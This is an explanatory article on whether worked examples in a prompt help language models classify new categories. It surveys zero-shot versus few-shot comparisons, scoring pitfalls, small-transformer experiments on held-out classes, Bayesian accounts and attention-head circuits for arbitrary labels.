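# Do examples in the prompt help language models with new categories?

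## Demonstrations, zero-shot prompts and the meanings of a new category

In-context learning is a language model's use of worked examples in its prompt to perform a task, with no further training. Each example, an input together with its correct output, is called a demonstration. A few-shot prompt contains some demonstrations ("k-shot" means k of them), and a zero-shot prompt contains none. Demonstrations change only the model's input, not its weights, which are the numbers set by training. In-weights learning, by contrast, refers to whatever training has already stored in the weights.

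People who use a language model to sort text, such as news reports for a political science dataset or posts for a moderation team, eventually need a category that the model's training did not cover. Describing the category in writing takes little work. Demonstrations take more, because somebody has to find and label them, and they can make the model's classifications worse as well as better. Whether they are worth the effort depends on what "new" means in a given study and on what the prompt without demonstrations contained.

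The claim that a few examples in a prompt can replace training goes back to GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested the model with an instruction alone, with one demonstration, and with as many as fit in its context window, usually 10 to 100. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, accuracy was 64.3% with no demonstration, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with many. On LAMBADA, where the model must supply the last word of a passage, one demonstration lowered accuracy from 76.2% to 72.5% and many raised it to 86.4%, although the zero-shot prompt used a different format. On two tasks that involve comparing sentences or word uses, GPT-3 stayed close to chance. These results are dated, and most of them concern established benchmarks, not new categories. Brown and colleagues also left open whether GPT-3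 learned a task from its prompt or recognised one from its training.

### One task, three prompts

BFRS, a dataset of political violence in Pakistan, sorts news reports into twelve categories. Its codebook, the document that defines them, has an entry for riots that Halterman and Keith (2024), in *Codebook LLMs*, reproduce in full. The prompts below condense that entry and a neighbouring one. The reports are invented, and VIOLENT_PROTEST replaces a longer label. With label names only, the prompt reads:

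> Sort the report into RIOT or VIOLENT_PROTEST.
>
> Report: A mob beat police officers who had broken up a card game.
>
> Label:

With names and definitions, it becomes:

> Sort the report into one of these categories.
>
> RIOT: two sizeable groups fight, or one informal crowd turns violent. Neither side may be a state force.
>
> VIOLENT_PROTEST: people gather over a political event and violence follows, whether the crowd or the police begin it.
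>
> Report: A mob beat police officers who had broken up a card game.
>
> Label:

With definitions and two demonstrations:

> [The same instruction and the same two definitions]
>
> Report: Members of two student unions fought with sticks outside a hostel.
>
> Label: RIOT
>
> Report: Shopkeepers stoned a patrol that had come to clear their stalls.
>
> Label: VIOLENT_PROTEST
>
> Report: A mob beat police officers who had broken up a card game.
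>
> Label:

In ordinary English the mob is rioting, so the category names alone suggest RIOT. The definition rules that out, since the police are a state force, but it leaves some doubt because a card game doesn't seem political. The demonstration with the shopkeepers removes this doubt by showing how the coders treat clashes with police. The real codebook lists a very similar case, an attack on officers during a raid on a gambling den, under violent political gatherings.

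The codebook entry itself includes that case, so a BFRS prompt with "definitions only" may already contain a few examples. In practice, definitions and demonstrations are less distinct than the terms suggest.

### What the demonstrations have to beat

The effect of k demonstrations is Sₖ − S₀, where S₀ is the score of a zero-shot prompt on a set of test items and Sₖ is the score on the same items once the prompt has the demonstrations. This difference depends on which zero-shot prompt is used for S₀, so that choice needs care.

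Suppose a few-shot prompt scores 0.70 and a zero-shot prompt that gives only the category names scores 0.58 on the same reports. The demonstrations seem to add 0.12. But if a zero-shot prompt with full definitions scores 0.75, the few-shot prompt is 0.05 worse. A team that ran only the names-only comparison would report a success, even though a user who could write definitions would do better using those instead of the examples.

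Zero-shot baselines in the literature vary widely in how much information they give the model. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) gave the model only the input x and took the label y with the highest probability P(y | x). With demonstrations, they took the label with the highest P(y | x₁, y₁, …, xₖ, yₖ, x). Compared with this baseline, demonstrations supply more than the link between inputs and labels. They also show which labels exist, what sort of text to expect and what an answer looks like. In contrast, the zero-shot prompts in *Label-Centric Knowledge Retrieval for Zero-Shot Text Classification* (2026) include a definition for each label and boundary rules for pairs that are easy to confuse. A large model writes both from the label names and a task description. This helps with public concepts, but it cannot recover a convention that exists only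 in an institution's files.

Conventions of that kind are common. *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (2026) examines 34 test sets on which a zero-shot model called Jev did not match the originally published method. The causes it lists include annotation conventions missing from the prompt, and label sets that are very large or whose names do not convey their meaning. One reason to blame a missing convention is that accuracy recovers once the question includes it. In such a case, a single sentence stating the convention produces an improvement that might otherwise be credited to a demonstration.

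Some datasets have no written definitions to copy into a prompt. RVL-CDIP, a benchmark of 400,000 scanned pages in 16 categories, was released without any. Larson and Leach (2026) point out in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* that the "resume" category contains business cards, so the name alone misdescribes what belongs there. They had to write their own criteria before auditing the labels, and by those criteria about 10.5% are wrong. Demonstrations drawn from such a dataset would teach a model how the dataset was labeled, including the errors.

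The fairest test keeps the definitions in both prompts and adds demonstrations to one. *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (Mishra, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reports scores that allow this comparison on the same queries. On BFRS, Mistral-7B scored 0.449 with names only, 0.548 with the codebook, and 0.774 with the codebook and 20 demonstrations. The codebook accounts for about 0.10 of the total gain of 0.325. On CCC, a dataset of US protest events, Llama-3.3-70B's score fell from 0.664 to 0.652 and then 0.639 across the same three prompts, with an uncertainty of roughly 0.03 on each figure. The study is recent, but both models predate 2025, so the scores describe older models. The demonstrations were also retrieved, meaning that a search picked the most similar labelled texts for each query. For BFRS it searched a pool of nearly 21,000 labelled texts, which a user with a newly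 invented category would not have.

Li (2023), in *A Practical Survey on Zero-shot Prompt Design for In-context Learning*, reports an argument from 2021 that zero-shot prompts with careful instructions can outperform few-shot prompts. According to that argument, a model may treat the examples as part of a story to continue instead of as guidance about categories.

### Senses of "new"

Experimenters who control all the training data can ensure that a category is new by leaving it out. Tests of small transformers work this way, and Floyd, Lopez Rios and colleagues did the same with simulated chemical networks in *In-context learning emerges in chemical reaction networks without attention* (2026). They generated points in clusters, trained the networks on some of the clusters, and then measured accuracy on fresh points from those clusters and on points from new ones. When the training clusters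 were few and tight, accuracy stayed fairly high on fresh points from the old clusters but was low on new clusters. The network had memorised the clusters (in-weights learning) instead of learning to match a query to the labelled examples beside it. A good score on unseen items from known categories is therefore no evidence of how well a model handles unseen categories.

More often, "new" means that a category was not among those used to fine-tune a classifier, that is, to train an existing model further on labelled examples. In *Retrieval-Augmented Classification of Environmental Mitigations in Hydropower Licensing Documents* (2026), a fine-tuned BERT classifier scored an F1 of zero on categories absent from its training set, even after the researchers added written descriptions of all 135 categories to the training data. A language model with retrieved definitions in its prompt scored 0.556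 on the same group. These categories were not necessarily new to the language model, though, since its training data may have included many texts about environmental measures at dams.

The hydropower study calls these categories "zero-shot", a term with an older and a newer meaning. *A Zero-Shot Classification Approach for a Word-Guessing Challenge* (2022) describes the older usage, in which zero-shot learning concerns classes that have no labelled training data. In the newer usage, "zero-shot" describes a prompt with no demonstrations. A study can be zero-shot in either sense without meeting the other definition.

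Sometimes a new category is a familiar idea with an unfamiliar label. *Definition-Guided In-Context Learning for Zero-Shot Spoken Language Understanding* (2026) keeps the definitions of three categories fixed and varies their names. One category is called info_lookup in one version, category_1 in another and the made-up word vfeld in a third. The study compares definitions alone, one demonstration per class alone, and the two together. A harder variant reassigns real names, so that the definition of a rally appears under the label for a march. Mishra and colleagues use such swaps and note that they test whether a model adopts a new pairing of label and definition. The swaps do not test whether it can learn a new category boundary.

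A category can also be new because an institution has redefined a familiar word, and this may be the most important sense in practice. Halterman and Keith give the example of "protest". The Crowd Counting Consortium's dataset, CCC, includes rallies in support of a person or issue. CAMEO, another coding scheme for political events, excludes gatherings in support of a person or policy from its protest class. A model that applies the everyday meaning of the word will mislabel some events under at least one of these schemes. The same problem arises when a platform rewrites its moderation policy but keeps the old label.

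### Why newness is hard to guarantee

Of these senses of "new", only exclusion by construction guarantees that the model has not seen the category, and it requires control over all of the model's training data. If a model was trained on web text, a category missing from its fine-tuning set may have appeared often in its earlier training data. An invented word such as vfeld stands for an existing idea, even if the string of letters is new. A redrawn category boundary may have been online for months before the training data were collected.

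Brown and colleagues tried to remove their test sets from GPT-3's training data, but a bug in the filter left some of the overlap in place. Li and Flanigan (2023), in *Task Contamination*, found that models of the GPT-3 generation did surprisingly better on datasets published before the models' training data were gathered than on those published later. On classification tasks where contamination was impossible, the models, with or without demonstrations, rarely beat a rule that always gives the most common answer. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024) found a similar pattern in models that link images and text. Their zero-shot accuracy rose with how often a concept had occurred in training, and was lowest for concepts that had not occurred at all.

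Prior exposure does not necessarily distort every result. *Cross-domain Open-world Discovery* (2024) compares two versions of an image model, one trained on all of ImageNet and the other without pictures of the supposedly unseen classes. For "desk chair", the researchers removed desks, barber chairs, folding chairs and rocking chairs. The two versions differed only slightly, and the second version's smaller training set may explain part of the difference.

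When researchers can't control a model's training data, they can partly compensate by testing it on things that became well known after it was trained. *Visual Classification via Description from Large Language Models* (2022) tested CLIP, an image-text model that the study dates to February 2021, on two things that became famous later: the Ever Given, the ship that blocked the Suez Canal that March, and the word game Wordle. But the Ever Given had been at sea since 2018, so photographs of it could already have been online. Dates are even weaker evidence that a general category is new to a model than that a named object is.

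If a model already learned a supposedly new category in training, S₀ is high and demonstrations can add little, so a small Sₖ − S₀ is weak evidence about how much they help with unfamiliar categories. A large Sₖ − S₀ is also ambiguous, because demonstrations can help a model either learn a new category or retrieve one it learned in training.

### Which categories the demonstrations show

BFRS has a separate category for killings by drone. Suppose the label DRONE_ASSASSINATION is added to the example task, with a definition, but the demonstrations still show only RIOT and VIOLENT_PROTEST. The demonstrations convey the format and the style of the reports, and perhaps how literally the coders apply their rules. But they contain no drone strike, and the model may favor the two labels that recur in the prompt over one that appears only in the list. Such an experiment tests whether examples of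 some categories help with another. Its results should not be averaged with those from experiments in which the demonstrations include the tested category.

In the chemical-network task, the query always resembles one of the labelled examples, so the correct label is always in the prompt. Retrieved demonstrations may not include it. In the CCC experiments by Mishra and colleagues, the ten retrieved texts included the correct label for 94% of the development documents, but for only 12% of those in one rare category, labelled DEMONSTRATION.

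### Scores, and what an average can hide

Precision is the share of the items flagged for a category that really belong to it. Recall is the share of the category's items that the model flagged. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), so it is high only when both are high. The table applies these measures to 1,000 invented reports, of which 50 belong to a new category.

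| Category | Items | Zero-shot: flagged (right) | Zero-shot F1 | Few-shot: flagged (right) | Few-shot F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RIOT | 500 | 485 (350) | 0.71 | 512 (430) | 0.85 |
| VIOLENT_PROTEST | 450 | 465 (310) | 0.68 | 478 (390) | 0.84 |
| DRONE_ASSASSINATION (new) | 50 | 50 (40) | 0.80 | 10 (8) | 0.27 |
| Average weighted by items | | | 0.70 | | 0.82 |
| Plain average (macro-F1) | | | 0.73 | | 0.65 |

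With the zero-shot prompt, precision and recall on the new category are both 40/50, or 0.80. With demonstrations, precision is still 0.80 (8 of 10), but recall drops to 8/50, or 0.16. The weighted average still rises by 0.12 because the new category makes up only a twentieth of the items, but macro-F1, which counts every category equally, falls.

The same split occurs in real data. When Mishra and colleagues added demonstrations to Mistral-7B's codebook prompt for CCC, weighted F1 on the development set rose from 0.639 to 0.691, while macro-F1 fell from 0.382 to 0.343. They link this split to the rare categories that retrieval seldom reached. Weighted F1 can also make a model that has learned very little look better than it is. On CCC, Halterman and Keith got 0.51 by giving every document the most common label.

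F1 depends on the probability threshold for flagging an item, while AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, depends on how the model ranks the items. Suppose a model gives five reports probabilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 of belonging to the new category, and the reports at 0.9 and 0.6 do belong. A threshold of 0.8 yields an F1 of 0.67, and a threshold of 0.5 yields 0.80. A common estimate of AUPRC averages the precision at the rank of each report that belongs, which gives (1/1 + 2/3) ÷ 2 = 0.83. If demonstrations halved all five probabilities, a threshold of 0.5 would flag nothing and F1 would drop to zero, but AUPRC would stay at 0.83 because the ranking would be the same. Comparing the two scores can therefore show whether a model assigns probabilities that are too low or can no longer recognise the category. A random ranking has an AUPRC of about the category's share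 of the items, which is 0.05 for the drone category in the table.

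## Small transformers tested on classes left out of training

Researchers who train a small model from scratch can guarantee that a category is new to it, because they supply all the training data. But the model has not learned language, so its zero-shot prompt cannot contain a definition. These experiments can test whether demonstrations can teach a new class at all, but not whether they work better than a good written description.

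### Handwritten characters

Most later work builds on an experiment by Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), reported in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on Omniglot, a dataset of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets, with 20 drawings of each. Each character is a class, labelled with an arbitrary whole number. The model reads eight demonstrations, each a drawing followed by its label, and then must predict the label of a ninth drawing, the query.

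Each character keeps the same number throughout training. In some training sequences, called "bursty", three of the eight demonstrations show the query's character. Another three all show one other character, so that the model can't succeed by giving the most frequent label. In a bursty sequence, the model can answer correctly either by recalling the character's number from its weights (in-weights learning) or by finding the matching drawing in the prompt and copying the number beside it (in-context learning). In the remaining sequences, the demonstrations are random characters, and usually only recall works.

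Chan and colleagues measured in-context and in-weights learning separately. To test in-context learning, they showed the model four drawings of each of two characters it had never seen, and randomly assigned the labels 0 and 1 to the characters in each sequence. They compared only the model's scores for 0 and 1, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. The zero-shot score S₀ is also 0.5 by construction, because only the demonstrations reveal which character is 0. Any accuracy above that comes from the demonstrations, which always include the tested class. To test in-weights learning, they used characters from training with the same labels as in training, and the demonstrations showed only other characters. Guessing is then right about once in 1,600 attempts.

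In the first test, only the characters are new. The labels 0 and 1 were used for two other characters in training. According to the paper, this if anything makes the test harder, because the model has to override old associations.

The paper plots its accuracies, and its conclusions concern which changes to the training data raise or lower them. Increasing the share of bursty sequences or the number of classes raised accuracy on new characters and lowered recall of trained ones. With 90% of sequences bursty, accuracy on new characters improved as the training set grew from 100 characters to 1,600, and again when rotated and mirrored copies brought it to 12,800. It also rose when each character had several possible numbers, with one of them used consistently within a sequence. Messier drawings helped too, which surprised the researchers because variation within a class makes matching harder,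 but it evidently made memorising even harder. All of these changes make recall slow or unreliable, so matching becomes the better strategy.

In most runs, the models were good at either recalling characters from training or classifying new ones from demonstrations, but poor at the other. The exception came from skewed data, in which the character of rank x appears with a frequency proportional to 1/x^α. At α = 1, roughly the skew of word frequencies in natural languages, a single model could both recall the ten most common characters and classify new ones from demonstrations. But the scoring made this result look better than it was. When Chan and colleagues let the model choose among all its outputs instead of only 0 and 1, the α = 1 models did worse because they were less likely to answer with a label from the prompt, and a user would count any other answer as an error.

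Accuracy was only slightly higher when the researchers repeated the first test with characters seen in training, given random 0 and 1 labels. This is good evidence that demonstrations can do more than point a model to something it already knows. In *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024) distinguish learning a new task in context from recovering one seen in training, and they list the held-out characters among tests of the first. However, the model had been trained to compare pen drawings throughout training, and the test required the same comparison on unfamiliar shapes.

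The type of network also mattered. Recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sequence one item at a time, never rose above chance in the same experiment. But attention, the transformer component that compares items in the input with each other, may not be necessary for in-context learning. The simulated chemical networks that Floyd and colleagues trained have no attention, yet they came close to 100% on clusters they had never seen. Their task was more favourable to in-context learning, because the networks only had to identify which demonstration the query resembled, so there were no permanent labels to memorise.

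### An ability that fades with training

Chan and colleagues stopped training after 500,000 steps. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, ran the same set-up for up to 50 million steps. The model's ability to use random labels from the prompt peaked and then declined, while its error on the training task kept falling. Deeper models showed the same decline. More classes or a moderate skew slowed the decline, and a penalty on large weights (L2 regularisation) seemed to prevent it.

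Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, examined the internals of a smaller version, a transformer with two attention layers, 12,800 training characters and two demonstrations per sequence. Suppose training pairs character X with the label 24 and character Y with 25. One of their tests swaps these labels in the prompt, so that X appears with 25, and then asks for X's label. Their model answered 25 early in training, following the demonstrations, and 24 later, relying on its weights.

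The later strategy still used the prompt. When the correct label was missing from the demonstrations, the model chose it only 0.08% of the time, compared with 0.008% for random guessing. When the correct label was present but attached to the wrong character, the model chose it over the other label in the prompt 98.7% of the time. So the model used the prompt to narrow down the possible labels and its weights to choose among them. This strategy, called context-constrained in-weights learning, cannot work for a new character because the weights hold no label for that character.

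According to the paper, in-context learning appears even though another strategy later replaces it because the two share parts. In both, the second layer finds a label in the prompt and copies it to the output. Early in training, the first layer adds information to each label about the drawing before it, which lets the second layer find the label whose drawing matches the query. Later, the first layer attends only to the label, and the model stops using the prompt's pairing of drawings and labels.

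Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues tested this by transplanting layers. They used data with labels reshuffled in every sequence, where only in-context learning can work. A fresh network made little progress for a long time, but it learned quickly when its second layer came from a network that had finished normal training. But once a network had fully developed the later strategy, normal training no longer produced in-context learning.

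They condense the account into a small model of training. Leaving out its vector notation, the quantity that training minimises is

loss = (E_context + μ) × E_weights + α × C

Here E_context and E_weights measure how far each strategy is from complete, and C is a penalty for keeping both. The term μ is the error that remains with in-context learning even at its best. If μ is above zero, only the weight-based strategy can bring the loss to zero, so it eventually replaces in-context learning even though it develops more slowly. If μ is zero, in-context learning remains because it develops faster.

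The researchers therefore changed the data so that the matching demonstration was the same image as the query. Before, in-context learning had to match the query with a different drawing of the same character, which put it at a disadvantage to the weight-based strategy of matching the query with a fixed label. With the change, in-context learning lasted in the two-layer network and in a 12-layer one, where it showed no sign of declining by the end of the run. The result supports their account, but the method can't be used in practice because a user's demonstrations are never identical to the item in question. They measured persistence only with the label swap on trained characters, so they did not show that accuracy on held-out characters lasts.

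A follow-up from October 2026, *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues), did test held-out characters. It kept ten characters back and trained on the other 1,613 for 40 million steps. Accuracy on the new characters again rose early and then gradually declined. Two unusual designs kept more of the ability to learn new characters from the prompt than an ordinary 12-layer transformer did. One applies the same layers repeatedly, and the other starts shallow and duplicates its layers during training. The second did about as well as an ordinary four-layer model, so its shallow start may explain much of the benefit.

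Kapl and colleagues also ran a version in which the labels 0 and 1 were swapped at random between training sequences, so the models could not memorise a fixed label for each character. All the designs then reached nearly 100% accuracy on the held-out characters within a million steps, compared with 50% for guessing. Ten characters are a small sample of new classes, but the results clearly differ from those of the first version. A transformer can learn to handle new classes from demonstrations almost perfectly, but whether it keeps this ability depends on whether its training also rewards memorising.

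### A new label and a new rule

The held-out characters are new classes, but sorting them takes the same rule the model practised, which is to give a drawing the label of the drawing it resembles. A category can also be new because sorting it takes a rule the model has not practised.

A hypothetical model is trained only on sequences in which a cut-off on the number line separates two labels. The cut-off and the label words change from one sequence to the next. The table shows two prompts, each with four demonstrations and the query −5. The words "vfeld" and "drosk" never occurred in training.

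| | −4 | −1 | 1 | 4 | Correct answer for −5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New labels, known rule | vfeld | vfeld | drosk | drosk | vfeld |
| New labels, new rule | drosk | vfeld | vfeld | drosk | drosk |

In the first row, any cut-off between −1 and 1 fits every demonstration. The model only has to place −5 on the correct side and copy the word used there, so it doesn't matter that the word is unfamiliar. In the second row, the rule is distance from zero, and no cut-off fits more than three of the four demonstrations. A cut-off between −4 and −1 gets three right and gives drosk for the query, while one between 1 and 4 also gets three right but gives vfeld. A model that has learned only cut-off rules therefore has no basis for choosing between the two words, even though the right one appears twice in the prompt.

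Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Can In-Context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Tasks?*, ran similar experiments with functions. They trained GPT-2-type transformers from scratch on linear functions, y = w · x, where x is a list of 20 random numbers and w is a list of 20 random multipliers that changes with every sequence. Given enough demonstrations, the model predicted outputs with almost no error, even for multipliers it had never seen. They then gave it demonstrations of quadratic functions, in which each number in x is squared before the multiplication. Its error approached that of a linear function fitted to the same demonstrations by ordinary training. The error also peaked at 20 demonstrations, the same as the number of multipliers to estimate, as is known to happen with linear fits. Training on up to a million different linear functions did not improve its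 predictions for quadratic ones.

To choose each label, the researchers computed w · x, scaled it, rounded it down, and added an offset s, which gave a position in a long list of label vectors. Changing s replaces all the labels but keeps the rule the same. They trained three models, with offsets from 100 to 200, 100 to 1,000 and 100 to 2,000, and tested them on offsets from 3,000 to 3,100, where every label was new. Only the model with the widest training range succeeded. When they replaced the linear rule with a quadratic one, all three models failed, and that model did no better than the other two. The prompt contained about 50 demonstrations, so the correct label was very likely among them.

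These 2024 results come from very small models, but they show why a model's success with an invented label name is weak evidence that it can handle an unfamiliar category boundary.

### The prompt as evidence about known tasks

A common explanation for both results treats the model as a Bayesian reasoner, meaning one that starts with beliefs about which tasks are likely and updates them on evidence. Training supplies a set of known tasks t, each with a prior probability P(t) that reflects how common it was. The demonstrations are evidence about which task the prompt comes from:

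P(t | prompt) ∝ P(t) × P(y₁ | x₁, t) × … × P(yₖ | xₖ, t)

The prediction for a query x is then an average over the known tasks, weighted by these probabilities:

P(y | x, prompt) = Σₜ P(t | prompt) × P(y | x, t)

On this view, demonstrations select a task rather than teach a new one. If a task has prior probability P(t) = 0, its probability stays at zero however many demonstrations of it the prompt contains, because each update multiplies the prior.

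Suppose a model was trained on two equally common tasks, "repeat the number" and "double it", with random noise of variance 1 in the outputs. A user now wants numbers tripled. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (Turnbull and Simon, 2026) uses a version of the formula for such tasks in which a task's weight is exp(−½ × the sum of its squared errors).

- After the demonstration 1 → 3, "repeat" has missed by 2 and "double" by 1. Their weights are 0.135 and 0.607, which gives "double" a probability of 82%. For the query 3 the model predicts about 5.5.
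- After a second demonstration, 2 → 6, the squared misses add up to 20 and 5. "Double" now has a probability above 99.9%, and the prediction is 6.0.

The correct answer is 9, which is triple the input of 3. More demonstrations of tripling make the model assign more probability to doubling, so its prediction never exceeds 6. A method that assigned some probability to every multiplier, and more to smaller ones, would predict 7.5 from the same two demonstrations and approach 9 as more were added.

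Wang and colleagues found behaviour that fits this account. They trained a transformer on linear functions, quadratic functions and small neural networks together, then tested it on other kinds of function, such as cubic ones. It did about as well as the best of three models each trained on a single kind, as if it had picked the most suitable known kind from the demonstrations. They also argue that the choice depends on how well a known task fits the outputs in the prompt and how closely its training inputs resemble the prompt's inputs. Their proof that the fit to the outputs matters requires a condition that cannot hold when inputs have more than one dimension, so their numerical experiments are better support for that claim.

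Other experiments conflict with the strict version of the theory. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) described each linear task as a direction in ten-dimensional space and trained transformers only on directions within a certain angle of a fixed pole. For a task outside that region, an ideal Bayesian reasoner can at best choose the nearest direction inside it. The transformers did better, and once the training region reached about 120° from the pole, they handled every direction almost equally well, including those nearly opposite the pole. A region that wide covers about 94% of all directions, so few were left to generalise to. But models trained on a region of only 45°, which covers less than 1% of all directions, also had some success outside it.

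With few demonstrations, the models trained on narrow regions beat ordinary least squares, the standard all-purpose method, on tasks from their own region. Training on a narrow region builds in strong assumptions about the task, which make up for missing evidence when they are correct.

If training rewards a model for recognising its training tasks, a perfectly trained model should fail on new ones. Turnbull and Simon address this puzzle by proposing that the solution that works on new tasks is an unfinished version of the one that memorises training tasks. They analysed kernel machines, which are simple enough to treat mathematically, on linear tasks. These models first learn to predict from the average training task. They then learn a simple formula that estimates the task from the demonstrations and works as well for new tasks as for old ones. Only with much more data do they learn the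 complicated corrections that shift every estimate towards a training task.

This would explain why in-context learning fades, and it doesn't require the competing circuits of the 2025 account, since kernel machines cannot form circuits. Both explanations may be right in their own settings, because one concerns classifying images and the other linear functions. Turnbull and Simon tested theirs on 12-layer transformers trained on 256 tasks. They kept the number of tasks fixed but changed the set's kurtosis, which measures how far the tasks depart from a bell curve in their extremes and which the theory links to memorising. Reducing the kurtosis delayed memorising, and when they removed it entirely, the transformer could still handle new tasks at the end of training. Having many training tasks may therefore help mainly because it makes the set as a whole more regular.

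In all these exceptions, the new tasks were linear, like the training tasks. Strictly speaking, the new multipliers had no prior support, but linear rules did. The theory's prediction therefore fits kinds of rules better than individual tasks.

### From small models to large ones

Experiments with small models show that transformers can classify members of a class that was absent from all their training, using only demonstrations in the prompt. Whether they learn to do this depends on the make-up of the training data.

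Sizes and timings transfer less well to language models. The fading appeared when the same characters kept the same labels over millions of training steps, and ordinary text rarely repeats such fixed pairings. Kapl and colleagues also trained language models with up to 3 billion parameters. The models' scores on 19 tasks, measured with ten demonstrations, improved during training. But those tasks include familiar ones, such as word translation and matching people to occupations, so the scores don't show how the models' ability with unfamiliar categories changed.

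Wang and colleagues tested a new rule on a real language model, Llama-3-8B from 2024. They sorted words into ten groups by applying a random formula to the numbers the model uses to represent each word. The model's accuracy stayed near 10%, the level of guessing, although it did much better when the prompt repeated the same words and it only had to copy. A small transformer trained on a reduced version of the task learned it, so the task itself was not impossible. However, a moderation team would not define a category with a random formula. Most new categories in practice recombine ideas that appear often in a language model's training data, and a later section covers such combinations. It is hard to say whether the rule for such a category has no prior support or only an unusual mixture of familiar support, and experiments on small models cannot settle this.

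## How demonstrations with unfamiliar labels work inside a language model

The small transformers in the previous section learned to use arbitrary labels because they were trained on almost nothing else. Models trained on ordinary text can also use such labels, and *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) traces how they do it in three open models of 3 to 4 billion parameters (Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B).

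The pairing of a label, such as foo, with a category is new to these models. Most of the categories are familiar, such as food, Spanish sentences or good news, but one set of prompts sorts nonsense words by their endings. The demonstrations include the tested category. Most prompts have two categories and at most twelve demonstrations. No prompt has instructions or definitions, so the model can learn what the labels mean only from the demonstrations. The study can therefore explain how demonstrations work, but it cannot show whether they add anything to a written definition.

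### One prompt, step by step

A shortened prompt in the same format, with invented sentences, looks like this:

> The waiter forgot our order -> bar
>
> We danced until sunrise -> foo
>
> The heating broke again -> bar
>
> My sister won the race -> foo
>
> The train left without us ->

The right answer is bar, the label for bad experiences.

The model splits the text into tokens (words or parts of words) and represents each one by a long list of numbers. Each layer adds to the numbers in that list, and the running total is called the token's residual stream. Attention heads move information between tokens. Qwen3-4B has 32 heads in each of its 36 layers. A head gives every earlier token a match score and copies more information from the tokens that score higher. The features that determine a token's score are called its key, and the information the head copies is called its value.

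In Qwen, about twenty heads in the middle layers copy the class of each sentence, here good or bad, into the residual stream of the label token after it. The first "bar" token then encodes both the label and the class of the sentence before it, which is bad. Other heads compute the class of the query at the final arrow. About ninety heads in the upper layers attend strongly to label tokens with a matching class and copy those labels to the arrow. Later components turn the result into a prediction, while about two dozen heads lower the score of the last label seen, here "foo".

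In *Revisiting In-context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models*, Cho and colleagues (2024) had outlined a similar sequence. When they cut the links that carry labels to the query in Llama 3 8B, accuracy fell from 69% to 58%, while cutting the same number of random links changed it by less than 0.1 points. The reduced accuracy was still above the 51% the model reached without demonstrations, so the demonstrations evidently also helped in some other way.

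### Swapping activations to test cause

A head that attends to a label may still have no influence on the answer. To test for influence, Gao and Gao used activation patching. They ran a model on two prompts that matched token for token except in one place, then copied the internal numbers, called activations, from the first run into the same place in the second. If the second run's answer moves towards the first's, the copied activations carry information that affects the answer.

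They measured the effect on the margin:

margin = ln P(correct label) − ln P(other label)

The margin is measured in nats. A margin of 2 nats means the model gives the correct label about seven times the probability of the other one.

In Qwen, replacing one demonstration's sentence with a sentence of the other class lowered the margin by 2.87 nats. Patching only what heads in layers 21 to 29 take from the label tokens reproduced 2.35 nats of that drop. In a control, substituting a different sentence of the same class changed the margin by 0.08 nats, and no patch from that prompt moved it by more than 0.06. The label token therefore passes on the class of its sentence and almost nothing else about it.

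Swapping foo and bar throughout the prompt showed where the label itself is stored. Patching the values at the label tokens in the same layers reproduced 86% of the effect, while random sets of heads of the same size moved the margin by 0.03 or less. The researchers also disabled twenty of the label-copying heads by replacing each head's output with its average. This lowered the margin by 0.74, while disabling twenty random heads changed it by 0.02.

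*Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) shows why such controls matter. Patching activations from a prompt about adding clock times into one about subtracting them raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.21. A control patch from another subtraction prompt raised it by 1.34, so the activations carried general features of the prompt, and the first increase is not evidence that the patch transferred addition.

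In Gao and Gao's models, no single head was essential. Disabling the most important one in Qwen reduced performance by 0.14 nats. Yu and Ananiadou (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?*, seem to have found a greater dependence on a few heads in two older models, Llama-7B and GPT-J. Disabling 12 heads, about 1% of the total, cut accuracy on foo/bar prompts from 87.6% to 24.4%. But six of these heads push the model towards foo and six towards bar. Without the foo heads, Llama's accuracy fell from 86% to almost zero when foo was correct, and rose from 89% to 99% when bar was correct. Much of the drop therefore came from a bias towards one word, and doesn't prove that the model could no longer tell the categories apart.

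### The pull of the latest label

The label-copying heads favour recent demonstrations. In Qwen, their match scores rise by 0.5 to 0.85 nats from the first label to the last. The heads that push against the latest label offset this. Disabling 24 of them made the model prefer whichever label came last, although it also nearly tripled the average margin, adding 1.39 nats compared with 0.22 for disabling random heads. When these heads were active, reordering the demonstrations left the average margin unchanged but still moved the margin by more than a nat on half of the prompts.

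Researchers disagree about what causes the preference for recent demonstrations. Yu and Ananiadou attribute it to the signals that mark each token's position, and removing these signals from the 12 attention heads they studied reduced the preference by 17%. Cho and colleagues found that a model encodes texts more similarly when they are close together, whatever their content, so a demonstration near the query looks like a better match than it is. Both explanations could be true.

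The opposing heads don't protect the model from every misleading demonstration. In Qwen3-4B and other models, *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) identifies late-layer heads that follow a single wrong demonstration among correct ones. Disabling a few of these heads improved performance by up to 10% in relative terms.

### When no label appears twice

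With one demonstration per category, the model gave the right label only about 20% of the time. Accuracy was 60 to 80% with two demonstrations per category and 96% with six. But a label that appeared only once did not hurt accuracy as long as other labels in the prompt repeated, so having few demonstrations of the correct label cannot fully explain the low accuracy.

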